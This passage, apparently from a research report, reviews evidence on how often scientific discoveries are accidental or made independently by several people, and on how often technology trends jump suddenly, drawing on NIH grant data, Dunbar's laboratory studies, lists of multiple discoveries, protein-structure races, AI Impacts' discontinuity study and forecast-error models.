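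Even a complete mismatch can be deliberate. An applicant may plan several studies and mention only the main one in the abstract. A paper may also credit both a cancer grant and a diabetes grant, so that its cancer label is unexpected for the diabetes grant but planned under the cancer grant. Papers in the data are linked to about 1.7 grants on average, so this could happen often. Researchers also sometimes change direction for practical reasons. *Why researchers change direction*, from the Research on Research Institute, mentions public health priorities, which can draw people towards a disease, and flexible grants that let them pursue promising new directions. Aslan and colleagues accept that an "unexpected" category may not have surprised the investigators.

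The method also misses accidents that stay within a category. If a spill in a cancer laboratory led to a new cancer drug, all the labels might still match. So the 70 per cent is not even an upper limit on the share of papers that involved an accident.

Highly cited papers do not have more unexpected categories than other papers. When the researchers looked only at the most cited 10, 5 or 1 per cent, their main figures changed by at most 1.4 per cent. This suggests that important work does not come disproportionately from unplanned directions. Grants from targeted calls, in which the NIH asks for work on a defined problem, were about 4 percentage points more likely than other grants to produce a paper with an unexpected category, though disease-related grants produced a slightly smaller share of such categories. Targeting money at a problem does not seem to keep research within its expected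 categories, at least as these labels measure it.

### Surprises at laboratory meetings

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist then at McGill University, collected his evidence while the research was going on. He spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and followed 19 projects. *How scientists think* explains that he looked for where new ideas appeared and settled on the weekly laboratory meeting. He recorded the meetings and interviewed the scientists before and after them. Interviews, notebooks and papers were less reliable than the meetings, because scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed. Any survey that asks about a paper years later must have the same weakness.

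Dunbar found a smaller share of unexpected data in four meetings of one laboratory than the "more than half" that people often cite his research for. He and his student Lisa Baker had two coders classify 70 findings from six experiments. The coders classified a finding as unexpected if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise, and as exploratory if the scientist had made no prediction.

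| Type of finding | Number | Share of all 70 | Share of the 40 that were not exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 22 | 31% | 55% |
| Unexpected | 18 | 26% | 45% |
| Exploratory | 30 | 43% | n/a |

The unexpected share is 26 per cent if the denominator includes experiments that scientists ran just to see what would happen, and 45 per cent if it doesn't. Neither figure is a fair average for molecular biology, because Dunbar and Baker chose this laboratory for its many expected and unexpected findings.

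Eight of the 18 surprises agreed with the scientist's hypothesis and were unexpected only in some other respect, such as an effect much larger than predicted. Scientists proposed new hypotheses after 4 of these. The other 10 surprises contradicted the hypothesis, and scientists proposed new ones after 8 of them. The rest of the laboratory also paid more attention to unexpected findings, with 176 exchanges about them and 23 about expected ones.

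Scientists tended to ignore surprises that came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption, such as a guess about how to make the experiment work. They followed up early surprises that challenged a central belief in the field, and late surprises of either kind. A minor surprise could therefore lead nowhere just because it came early.

Unexpected findings are far more common than breakthroughs. Eighteen unexpected findings in four meetings is 4.5 per meeting, so if those meetings were typical, a laboratory that met weekly would have more than 200 a year. Dunbar followed four projects in this laboratory, and two led to scientific discoveries during the year. The laboratory had other projects, so these figures do not give the exact share of unexpected findings that lead to discoveries, but only a small fraction can lead to anything major.

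### An experiment with library shelves

This evidence doesn't show what happens when scientists have more chance encounters. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) studies this through a natural experiment, an outside change that altered people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In the 1980s, when scientists relied mainly on library shelves to find articles, North American research libraries were adopting new cataloguing rules.

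Under the old rules, libraries shelved most journals alphabetically by title, but if a title contained an organisation's name, they shelved the journal under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore under A. The new rules moved it to J, so a doctor fetching it walked past different journals. The move had nothing to do with those journals' subjects. In the Library of Congress records, 601 of 9,750 English-language journals had an organisation's name in the title.

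The researchers examined about 2.4 million publications by more than 520,000 scientists at 115 universities. They first checked that shelf position mattered. After a journal moved, scientists who had used it became less likely to cite its old neighbours and more likely to cite its new ones. The researchers then compared changes at universities that had adopted the rules with changes at universities that had not yet adopted them. After adoption, the chance that a scientist cited an unfamiliar journal rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, from a base of about 69 per cent.

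Nahm and colleagues tested whether the encounters led to more original work, using an index based on how later papers cite a publication. A paper is rated disruptive if it draws attention away from the work it builds on, and consolidating if it draws attention towards it. The new rules had no clear average effect on either type of paper.

The effect varied between scientists. Those who had cited widely outside their main field became more likely to publish disruptive papers, with an estimated gain of about 8 per cent for the most open scientists relative to the least open. Those who had published mostly in one field did not gain, and they became slightly more likely to publish consolidating papers.

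The adoption dates are a weak point. The researchers found them for only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the rest. Nearly nine in ten universities therefore count as adopting in the same year, which leaves few useful comparisons between early and late adopters. If broadly read scientists changed how they worked in the 1980s for some other reason, that change could be mistaken for an effect of the shelves. The results held when the researchers used only libraries with known dates, and again in a smaller group that adopted in other years.

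The study gives no rate of accidental discovery, since citing an unfamiliar journal is not the same as making a discovery. It does suggest that more chance encounters will not necessarily produce more breakthroughs. A forecaster who expects better search tools to increase accidental discoveries would need to show that users are likely to follow up on what they find.

### Reconciling the rates

Estimates for highly cited papers fall near both ends of the range. Nearly half of the top-cited American papers answered a question that the researchers had not originally posed, while only 8.3 per cent of the authors in Campanario's study mentioned serendipity. Both figures can be right if most unplanned results come from pursuing new questions rather than from accidents. The figures may also differ because the survey required a yes or no answer, while the authors in Campanario's study chose what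 to mention.

The unit of counting can make as much difference. If 26 per cent of findings are unexpected and they occur independently, a project with ten findings has a 95 per cent chance of at least one surprise. Almost every discovery would then involve a surprise, even if very few began with one. This is one way to reconcile Dunbar's frequent surprises with the one in six major discoveries that had a reported serendipitous moment.

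The most relevant rates for strictly accidental discovery range from about 8 per cent to Thagard's 25 per cent, and even these include cases in which luck only helped a planned search. Treating the NIH study's 70 per cent as the rate of accidents would probably overstate their frequency several times over.

| Rate | Source | What counts | Out of what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Campanario | Any mention of serendipity | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | The papers' authors, unprompted |
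| 10% | López-Muñoz and colleagues | An accidental finding that led to the drug | 20 antidepressants | The researchers, from papers, company documents and interviews |
| 11–13% | Aslan and colleagues | No category in common with the grant | 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers | A classifier |
| About 17% | *Predictable serendipity* | A reported serendipitous moment | Over 750 major discoveries | Whoever reported the moment |
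| 17% | Herbert and colleagues | Serendipitous discovery, definition not given | A survey of over 3,000 researchers | The respondents |
| 24%, and up to 33% | Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | A positive influence of serendipity (24% figure) | Marketed drugs, and cancer drugs | The researchers |
| About 25% | Thagard | Significant reliance on chance | 100 breakthrough discoveries | Thagard |
| 26% or 45% | Dunbar | A result the scientist had not predicted | 70 findings, or the 40 that were not exploratory | Two coders, from recorded meetings |
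| 40% | Nagaoka and colleagues, Japanese follow-up | A main result that answered an unposed question, recognised during the research | Papers by scientists in Japan | The papers' authors |
| 42–49% | Nagaoka and colleagues, US | A main result that answered an unposed question | Ordinary and top-cited papers | The papers' authors |
| 58% | Schindler | An observation that came before theory and surprised scientists | 33 prize-winning discoveries of new kinds or properties in physics | Schindler, from Nobel documents |
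| 58–70% | Aslan and colleagues | At least one category absent from the grant | 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers | A classifier |
| 65–75% | Nagaoka and colleagues, Japan | Any result that answered an unposed question | Ordinary and top-cited papers | The papers' authors |

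## Simultaneous discovery and the timing of breakthroughs

A forecaster can largely ignore an accident that only determines which laboratory makes a discovery first, because a rival would soon have made it anyway. But if nobody else was close, the accident may have brought the discovery forward by decades. Researchers can't rerun history to distinguish these cases, so they study multiple discoveries, in which two or more people or teams find the same thing independently. The time between the first and second discoveries is a rough measure of how long the world would have waited without the first.

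### The list of 1922 and Merton's argument

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, with a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, taken from histories of science and technology. Four people discovered sunspots in 1611, for example, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to a passage by Brian Potter quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

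At least one simultaneous discovery began with accidents. Ewald von Kleist in 1745 and Andreas Cuneus in 1746 each learned what the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, could do when it gave him an unexpected shock. Kleist's accident therefore made little difference to the timing of the invention.

Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person is known to have made. He called these singletons and thought they, not the multiples, needed special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished at his death that other scientists later made independently. Merton still gave genius a role, because he thought it would take a group of lesser scientists to rediscover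 what one genius had found.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) qualifies this claim by pointing out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut "wasteful" duplication to one or two grants, an apparently inevitable discovery might not happen for a long time.

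He also pointed out that a discovery can go unnoticed until someone repeats it. Ogburn and Thomas's list dates Gregor Mendel's work on heredity to 1865 and gives three rediscoverers, all in 1900. Most biologists therefore learned of Mendel's results 35 years after he found them, and they would have had the same results in 1900 without his experiments.

### Simonton's model of chance

Simonton explained multiples with a simple model of chance. Many scientists could make any given discovery, and each has a small probability of doing so. If an average of m people make each possible discovery, the share that exactly k people make follows the Poisson distribution, which comes from the same assumptions as the Poisson process:

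exp(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 1, the formula gives these shares:

| People who make the discovery | Share of all possible discoveries | Share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | n/a |
| One | 37% | 58% |
| Two | 18% | 29% |
| Three | 6% | 10% |
| Four or more | 2% | 3% |

If the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, about 26 per cent of possible discoveries are multiples, meaning that two or more people make them. That is 42 per cent of the discoveries that anyone makes. In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton reports a mean close to 1 from the historical lists. He puts the probability that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third, which requires a mean below about 1.1. The Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers in both Ogburn and Thomas's list and Merton's.

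The model explains how multiples can be common even though chance plays a large part. In the model, scientists miss more than a third of possible discoveries. Historians see only the discoveries that someone made, and because two-fifths of those are multiples, discovery looks inevitable. If it were close to inevitable, the mean would have to be much higher. With a mean of 5, scientists would miss fewer than 1 per cent of possible discoveries, and only about 3 per cent of those made would be singletons. Most multiples would then have at least four discoverers, whereas most entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list have two.

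The 37 per cent that nobody makes is the least certain figure, because lists of multiples contain no missed discoveries, and Simonton had to infer their number from the pairs, triples and larger groups. He later simulated six versions of the model, some of which let the chance of success vary or let scientists hear of each other's results. All six gave the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. The model also treats rivals a week apart the same as rivals a century apart, so it cannot show how much later a discovery would have come without its first discoverer.

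### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biology provides better evidence on timing. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and each protein has essentially one correct shape, so it is fairly clear when two teams have made the same discovery. Journals require researchers to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each result secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit.

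In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find teams that had unknowingly raced each other. They counted a race when two or more teams independently deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's result. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent.

If the winner of one of these races had dropped out, the structure would usually have arrived no more than about six months later, because the runner-up had already finished. This is partly a result of how a race is defined, since a team that finished two years later would not count as a rival. We cannot tell from these races how far behind the next team was in the other 95 per cent of projects.

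Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams that deposited before their rivals published. They used some of that time to add structures and analysis, so they could probably have finished the original project sooner.

Scientists overestimate how close their rivals are. The 822 structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey estimated, on average, a 27 per cent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the true figure was about 3 per cent. A discoverer's recollection that a rival was about to publish is therefore weak evidence that the discovery would have been made soon anyway.

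Competition also directly affects the timing of breakthroughs. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, develops a model in which the most promising projects attract the most rivals and are the most rushed. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, but produced lower-quality work.

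### Estimating the wait for a second discoverer

Close rivals are uncommon in other fields too. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by Warren Hagstrom, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of US patent applications.

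Michaël Bikard searched medical and biological papers for pairs that later authors often cited together in the same brackets, and found 10,927 such pairs. The papers in each pair usually appeared close together in time, often back to back in the same issue of a journal. His method cannot show the typical time gap for all discoveries, because it is best at finding papers that other scientists already treat as simultaneous.

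Clancy converts the risk of being beaten into a waiting time. If one scientist drops an idea and there is a constant 2 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
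|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% |
| 3% | 23 years | 54% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 12% |
| 50% | 1 year | One in a million |
| 90% | Under 4 months | Practically zero |

Clancy considers 2 to 3 per cent a year a generous estimate for an ordinary paper, but it is probably too low for proteins. Hill and Stein's 3 per cent covers only the two to six months between deposit and release, which is equivalent to roughly 6 to 17 per cent a year and a median wait of about 4 to 11 years.

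All these calculations give every idea the same chance of being discovered again, but many scientists work on some problems while others are ignored. Suppose half of all ideas have a 10 per cent chance each year of being discovered by someone else and the other half have none. After 20 years, 56 per cent of the ideas would still have only one discoverer. If every idea instead had the average chance of 5 per cent, the figure would be 36 per cent. Using an average rate therefore underestimates how often a second discovery takes a long time.

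Researchers mostly crowd around ideas that look important in advance. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved also received more citations over the next five years, 26 compared with 17. Clancy concludes that ideas are most at risk of a long delay when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. Many accidental discoveries fit this description, since nobody was looking for them.

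Wars and political divisions come closest to a rerun of history, because they separate scientists who would otherwise read each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Paper titles from the two sides grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematics also developed partly in isolation from each other during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

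These cases show that a discovery can be within reach for decades without a second group making it, but not how often this happens to major discoveries. Two groups that choose different topics may still find the most important results independently, and Clancy knows of no systematic comparison of the leading Soviet results with American ones.

### Loose matches and missing waits

Lists of multiples can make discovery look more inevitable than it was by stretching what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas paired Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on hydrostatics more than 1,800 years later. They also paired Giovanni Saccheri's geometry of 1733 with Nikolai Lobachevsky's of 1840. That second pair is a multiple only if both men made the same discovery, and even then a gap of 107 years doesn't suggest that a rival is usually close behind.

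Ogburn and Thomas knew about the difficulty. They acknowledged that Pierre-Simon Laplace's theory of how the solar system formed was more detailed than Immanuel Kant's, but listed the two together. They left out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey seemed too different.

Once a singleton becomes public, capable scientists have little reason to make the discovery again, so the historical record looks the same whether a rival was one week behind or no one else would have made it for a century. This makes Merton's claim about singletons almost impossible to test. Pievani points out in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* that there is no counterproof, and that a chain of coincidences can easily look like destiny in hindsight.

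Measured gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing tend to be short, because the second discoverer usually has to finish before hearing about the first. Long gaps show up mainly when news of the first discovery failed to spread, as with Mendel and Cavendish. Forecasters who used the typical gap to estimate how long a discovery would have taken without its first discoverer would therefore underestimate how much a lucky accident can speed up a discovery.

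### When an accident shifts the date by months or decades

An accident probably brings a discovery forward by only months if several teams are already working on the same recognised problem, or if many laboratories use equipment that would soon produce the same odd observation. The second condition is the new-tools argument, and the Leyden jar is a good example. Electrical experimenters across Europe had similar apparatus, so someone else was likely to get the same shock soon.

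A shift of decades in a discovery's timing is more plausible when few people are able to see the effect and there is no obvious reason to look for it. Even then, the chance of a second discovery can rise quickly as a field changes. Nobody repeated Mendel's discovery for 35 years and then three people did in one year, a pattern that a constant yearly chance would describe poorly.

An accident affects the timing of a discovery only if it is also the step that holds the discovery back. Benedictus discovered safety glass by accident when he dropped a flask, but he set the flask aside and returned to it only when the car market had created a need. If he had dropped it a few years later, but still before that need arose, drivers would have got safety glass at about the same time.

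Penicillin is harder to judge. Others had observed the effect before Fleming, so someone would probably have noticed it again fairly soon, but none of those earlier observations led to a drug. The Oxford team started from substances that other scientists had already described. Without Fleming's paper, it might have picked a different one, and the drug could have come a few years or a few decades later.

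## Sudden jumps in the performance records of past technologies

Even a discovery that comes decades early may not change the trend that a forecaster is following. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped ahead of such trends, to get a starting estimate of how likely AI is to do the same. It last revised the results substantially in 2020.

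### Converting a jump into years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for readers, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for metrics with historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, possible metrics included the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day and the cost of cleaning it. The researchers preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. They did not fully investigate about fifty of the suggestions.

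The researchers then calculated the past rate of progress at each data point. They judged whether progress up to then looked linear or exponential, and leaned towards exponential when it was unclear. They used the average rate between the first and last points of their chosen period, rather than fitting a line to all the points. If progress had sped up, they could start a new period, but only from the third point of the faster growth, so that one jump did not immediately redefine the trend. A point with fewer than two others before it could not count as a jump, because there was no past trend to compare it with.

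They then converted each gain into years:

(new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years since the last value

Suppose a metric had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once has no discontinuity.

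For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios. Grace (2020), in a blog post on the results, writes that explosives went from about half to about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT over roughly a thousand years. That is two doublings, at 500 years each. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is a little over 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses less rounded data and estimates about 7,000 years.

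The researchers recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. This judgment was subjective, but it removed many jumps that came from poor data. For example, estimates of European book production are often a hundred years apart, so a point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

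### How often the records jumped

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can break several records. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, was a jump in the speed of both passengers and military payloads.

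On average, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend but supplied 14 per cent of its progress, so each contributed about ten times as much as an average new data point. They occurred about 0.001 times per trend per year on average. If they follow a Poisson process, a single trend has a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a decade and a 5 per cent chance in fifty years. Someone who followed twenty unrelated trends would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one in a decade.

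These rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, which would make the rates too low, because they studied some trends for only part of their history.

The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. The figure of 0.001 is the average of the trends' individual rates. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.0002 discontinuities a year, because some of the metrics go back thousands of years with hardly any data. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to the present. But there is no clear sign that the rate has increased since then. Grace notes that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

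Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had only two discontinuities between them, neither large. This may be because anyone with enough money can break a size record by building something extreme, even if it is not very useful. A forecaster should therefore expect fewer jumps in a broad measure of usefulness than in a record for one feature.

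### Large jumps and famous advances without one

The nuclear jump exceeds 3,000 years of progress even if the earlier trend was linear, or if the exponential trend leaves out early gunpowder. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. But explosive power per dollar may not have improved. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from the bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price does not include the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows that one metric can jump by thousands of years without clear progress in a closely related one.

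Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Mercury, the first known example, superconducts below 4.2 kelvin above absolute zero. From 1911 the record temperature for superconductivity rose by an average of about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that it could not go much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had given up on the usual metal alloys found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. This contradicted the theory but was not far above the trend. The big jump came a year later with YBCO, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducts above 90 kelvin. YBCO put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

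Grace found a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that progress will continue at the old rate from the new level.

Several famous advances produced no discontinuity of ten years or more:

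- **Penicillin.** American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug already worked, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.
- **AlexNet.** This image-recognition program mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in a 2012 competition, while every other entry since the competition began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the trend, depending on how one measures error.
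- **Chess programs.** The rating of the best program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph.

The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the earlier trend was only two years long. A ten-year threshold is also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. If a metric grows by 2 per cent a year, a new record has to beat the trend by 22 per cent to count as a ten-year discontinuity. If the metric doubles every year, the record has to beat the trend by a factor of about a thousand. This method could therefore miss a jump in AI performance that has great practical importance.

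### Planned projects and surprise findings

Grace describes how each of the ten large robust events came about but does not sort them by whether anyone planned them. The classification in the last column of this table is this report's own, based on her accounts.

| Event | Record it broke | Jump in years | How it came about | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egyptians built their first colossal stone structure | Planned project |
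| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build a giant ship | Planned project |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The businessman Cyrus Field led repeated attempts to lay a cable | Planned project |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field raised more money and tried again | Planned project |
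| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away | Planned project |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Two airmen competed for a newspaper's cash prize | Planned project |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | The designer relied on a new theory that long decks could be less stiff | Planned project |
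| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | The Manhattan Project made use of the recent discovery of fission | Planned project that followed a surprise finding |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | The Soviet Union tested the R-7 rocket | Planned project |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Researchers followed up the unexpected ceramic of 1986 | Surprise finding |

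In Grace's account, eight of the ten events were planned projects with no surprise finding. YBCO is the hardest to classify. Its discovery was not strictly accidental, because the researchers were looking for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but the material far exceeded what anyone expected from theory or the trend.

The share of planned projects is high largely because of the metrics chosen. Records for size, span and altitude, such as those set by pyramids and bridges, can hardly be broken without a planned project. A laboratory finding can set a record directly in only a few of the trends, such as the one for superconductors. The table therefore shows that sudden jumps do not require accidents, but it does not show how often an accident causes a jump.

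Grace's post gives weak evidence on that second question. From a quick look, she estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science as important as the one behind YBCO. Only two such advances appear in the table, which would be about 3 per cent. But most of the 70 had no bearing on any of the 38 trends, so they could not have appeared in it, and many added to understanding without giving anyone a new capability.

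A planned project can still surprise forecasters, although some of these jumps were visible in advance. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes appeared in the transatlantic record as a single jump.

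The missile jump worked the same way. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest payload before it had crossed at 288 knots. Anyone who compared the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would leap when rockets reached that range. A forecaster can look for similar cases today, in which a newer technology is improving faster than the record holder but does not yet meet some requirement for competing with it.

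Other jumps depended more on demand than on technical ability. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth having. The Paris Gun carried a small payload and could hit only a target as large as a city. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable was a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

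The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the assumed trend. The figure of 400 years for the *Great Eastern* is based on exponential growth in ship size. British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that standard the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuño Sempere used length in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and got about 40 years, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899. He also studied the time needed to travel around the world. The improvement of 1870, when travellers could use liners and trains, equalled 740 years of progress measured in days and 1,986 years measured in the logarithm of days. Both figures are large, but a forecast based on the average size of past jumps depends on choices like these.

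### Sempere's fifty technologies

Cases picked for their jumps cannot give a base rate, so *A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020) used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and used his own judgement instead of measuring a trend. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

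This sample is a better reference class for technology in general, but Sempere's judgements are looser. He acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. To compare his results with those of AI Impacts, he assumed that a third of his big discontinuities would pass the group's test for large robust ones. That left 4 in 50, which he rounded to about 10 per cent. The assumption has a little support from a member of AI Impacts, who commented that the group had investigated eight of the technologies, nearly all of which Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and had confirmed three.

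Sempere found that technologies with a big discontinuity took an average of 88 years to have one, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This suggests that a technology that will have such a jump at some point has about a 1 per cent chance of it each year. Since 10 per cent of technologies have one, the chance for technologies in general is about 0.1 per cent a year, the same rate that AI Impacts found.

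The match depends partly on the assumption that only a third would pass the test. Without that assumption, the rate would be 0.24 per cent. The average wait also leaves out technologies that have not jumped yet but will, so the true wait is probably longer and the yearly rate lower. The two studies support only an order-of-magnitude estimate that a given technology has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, clear jump each year.

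For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point, with a 2 per cent chance each year if it is going to happen. He said he had not done this "in a principled way". He raised it partly because GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. A commenter disagreed, arguing that its developers had spent more money to follow a known trend. The commenter also considered a secret government AI project costing a trillion dollars, about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time. At the rate AI computation was then growing, even that project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

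Another commenter thought the distinction was of little use, because a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables can make almost any development look continuous, even one that overwhelmed people who were not following it. Sempere replied with the example of radar, which improved through several versions during the Second World War. He still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it.

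### The ordinary error of a technology forecast

A forecast can go badly wrong even without a sudden jump. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large these ordinary errors are. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each past date, they extended the average rate of change over the previous five years by up to 20 years, then compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with what happened.

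They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The shocks therefore accumulate instead of cancelling out. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ the number of years ahead, the average squared error is

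K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the drift. With m = 5, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty years. At twenty years, misjudging the drift accounts for 80 of the 100, so a longer record helps a forecaster a lot. The real squared errors grew with time in about this way but were roughly twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model to allow for this.

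A forecast of solar panel prices shows the effect of these errors. The price fell by about 10 per cent a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached 82 cents per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond's adjusted model gives a median price of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They estimated about a 5 per cent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

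These errors, like the discontinuities, can be expressed in years of progress at the old rate. For solar panels, one standard deviation of the 2030 forecast equals about ten years of progress, so a 17-year forecast could easily be off by ten years without any discontinuity. But the typical yearly shock equals only 1.5 years of progress, so a ten-year jump within a single year would be almost seven times the typical shock. If shocks follow a normal distribution, a jump that large should practically never happen.

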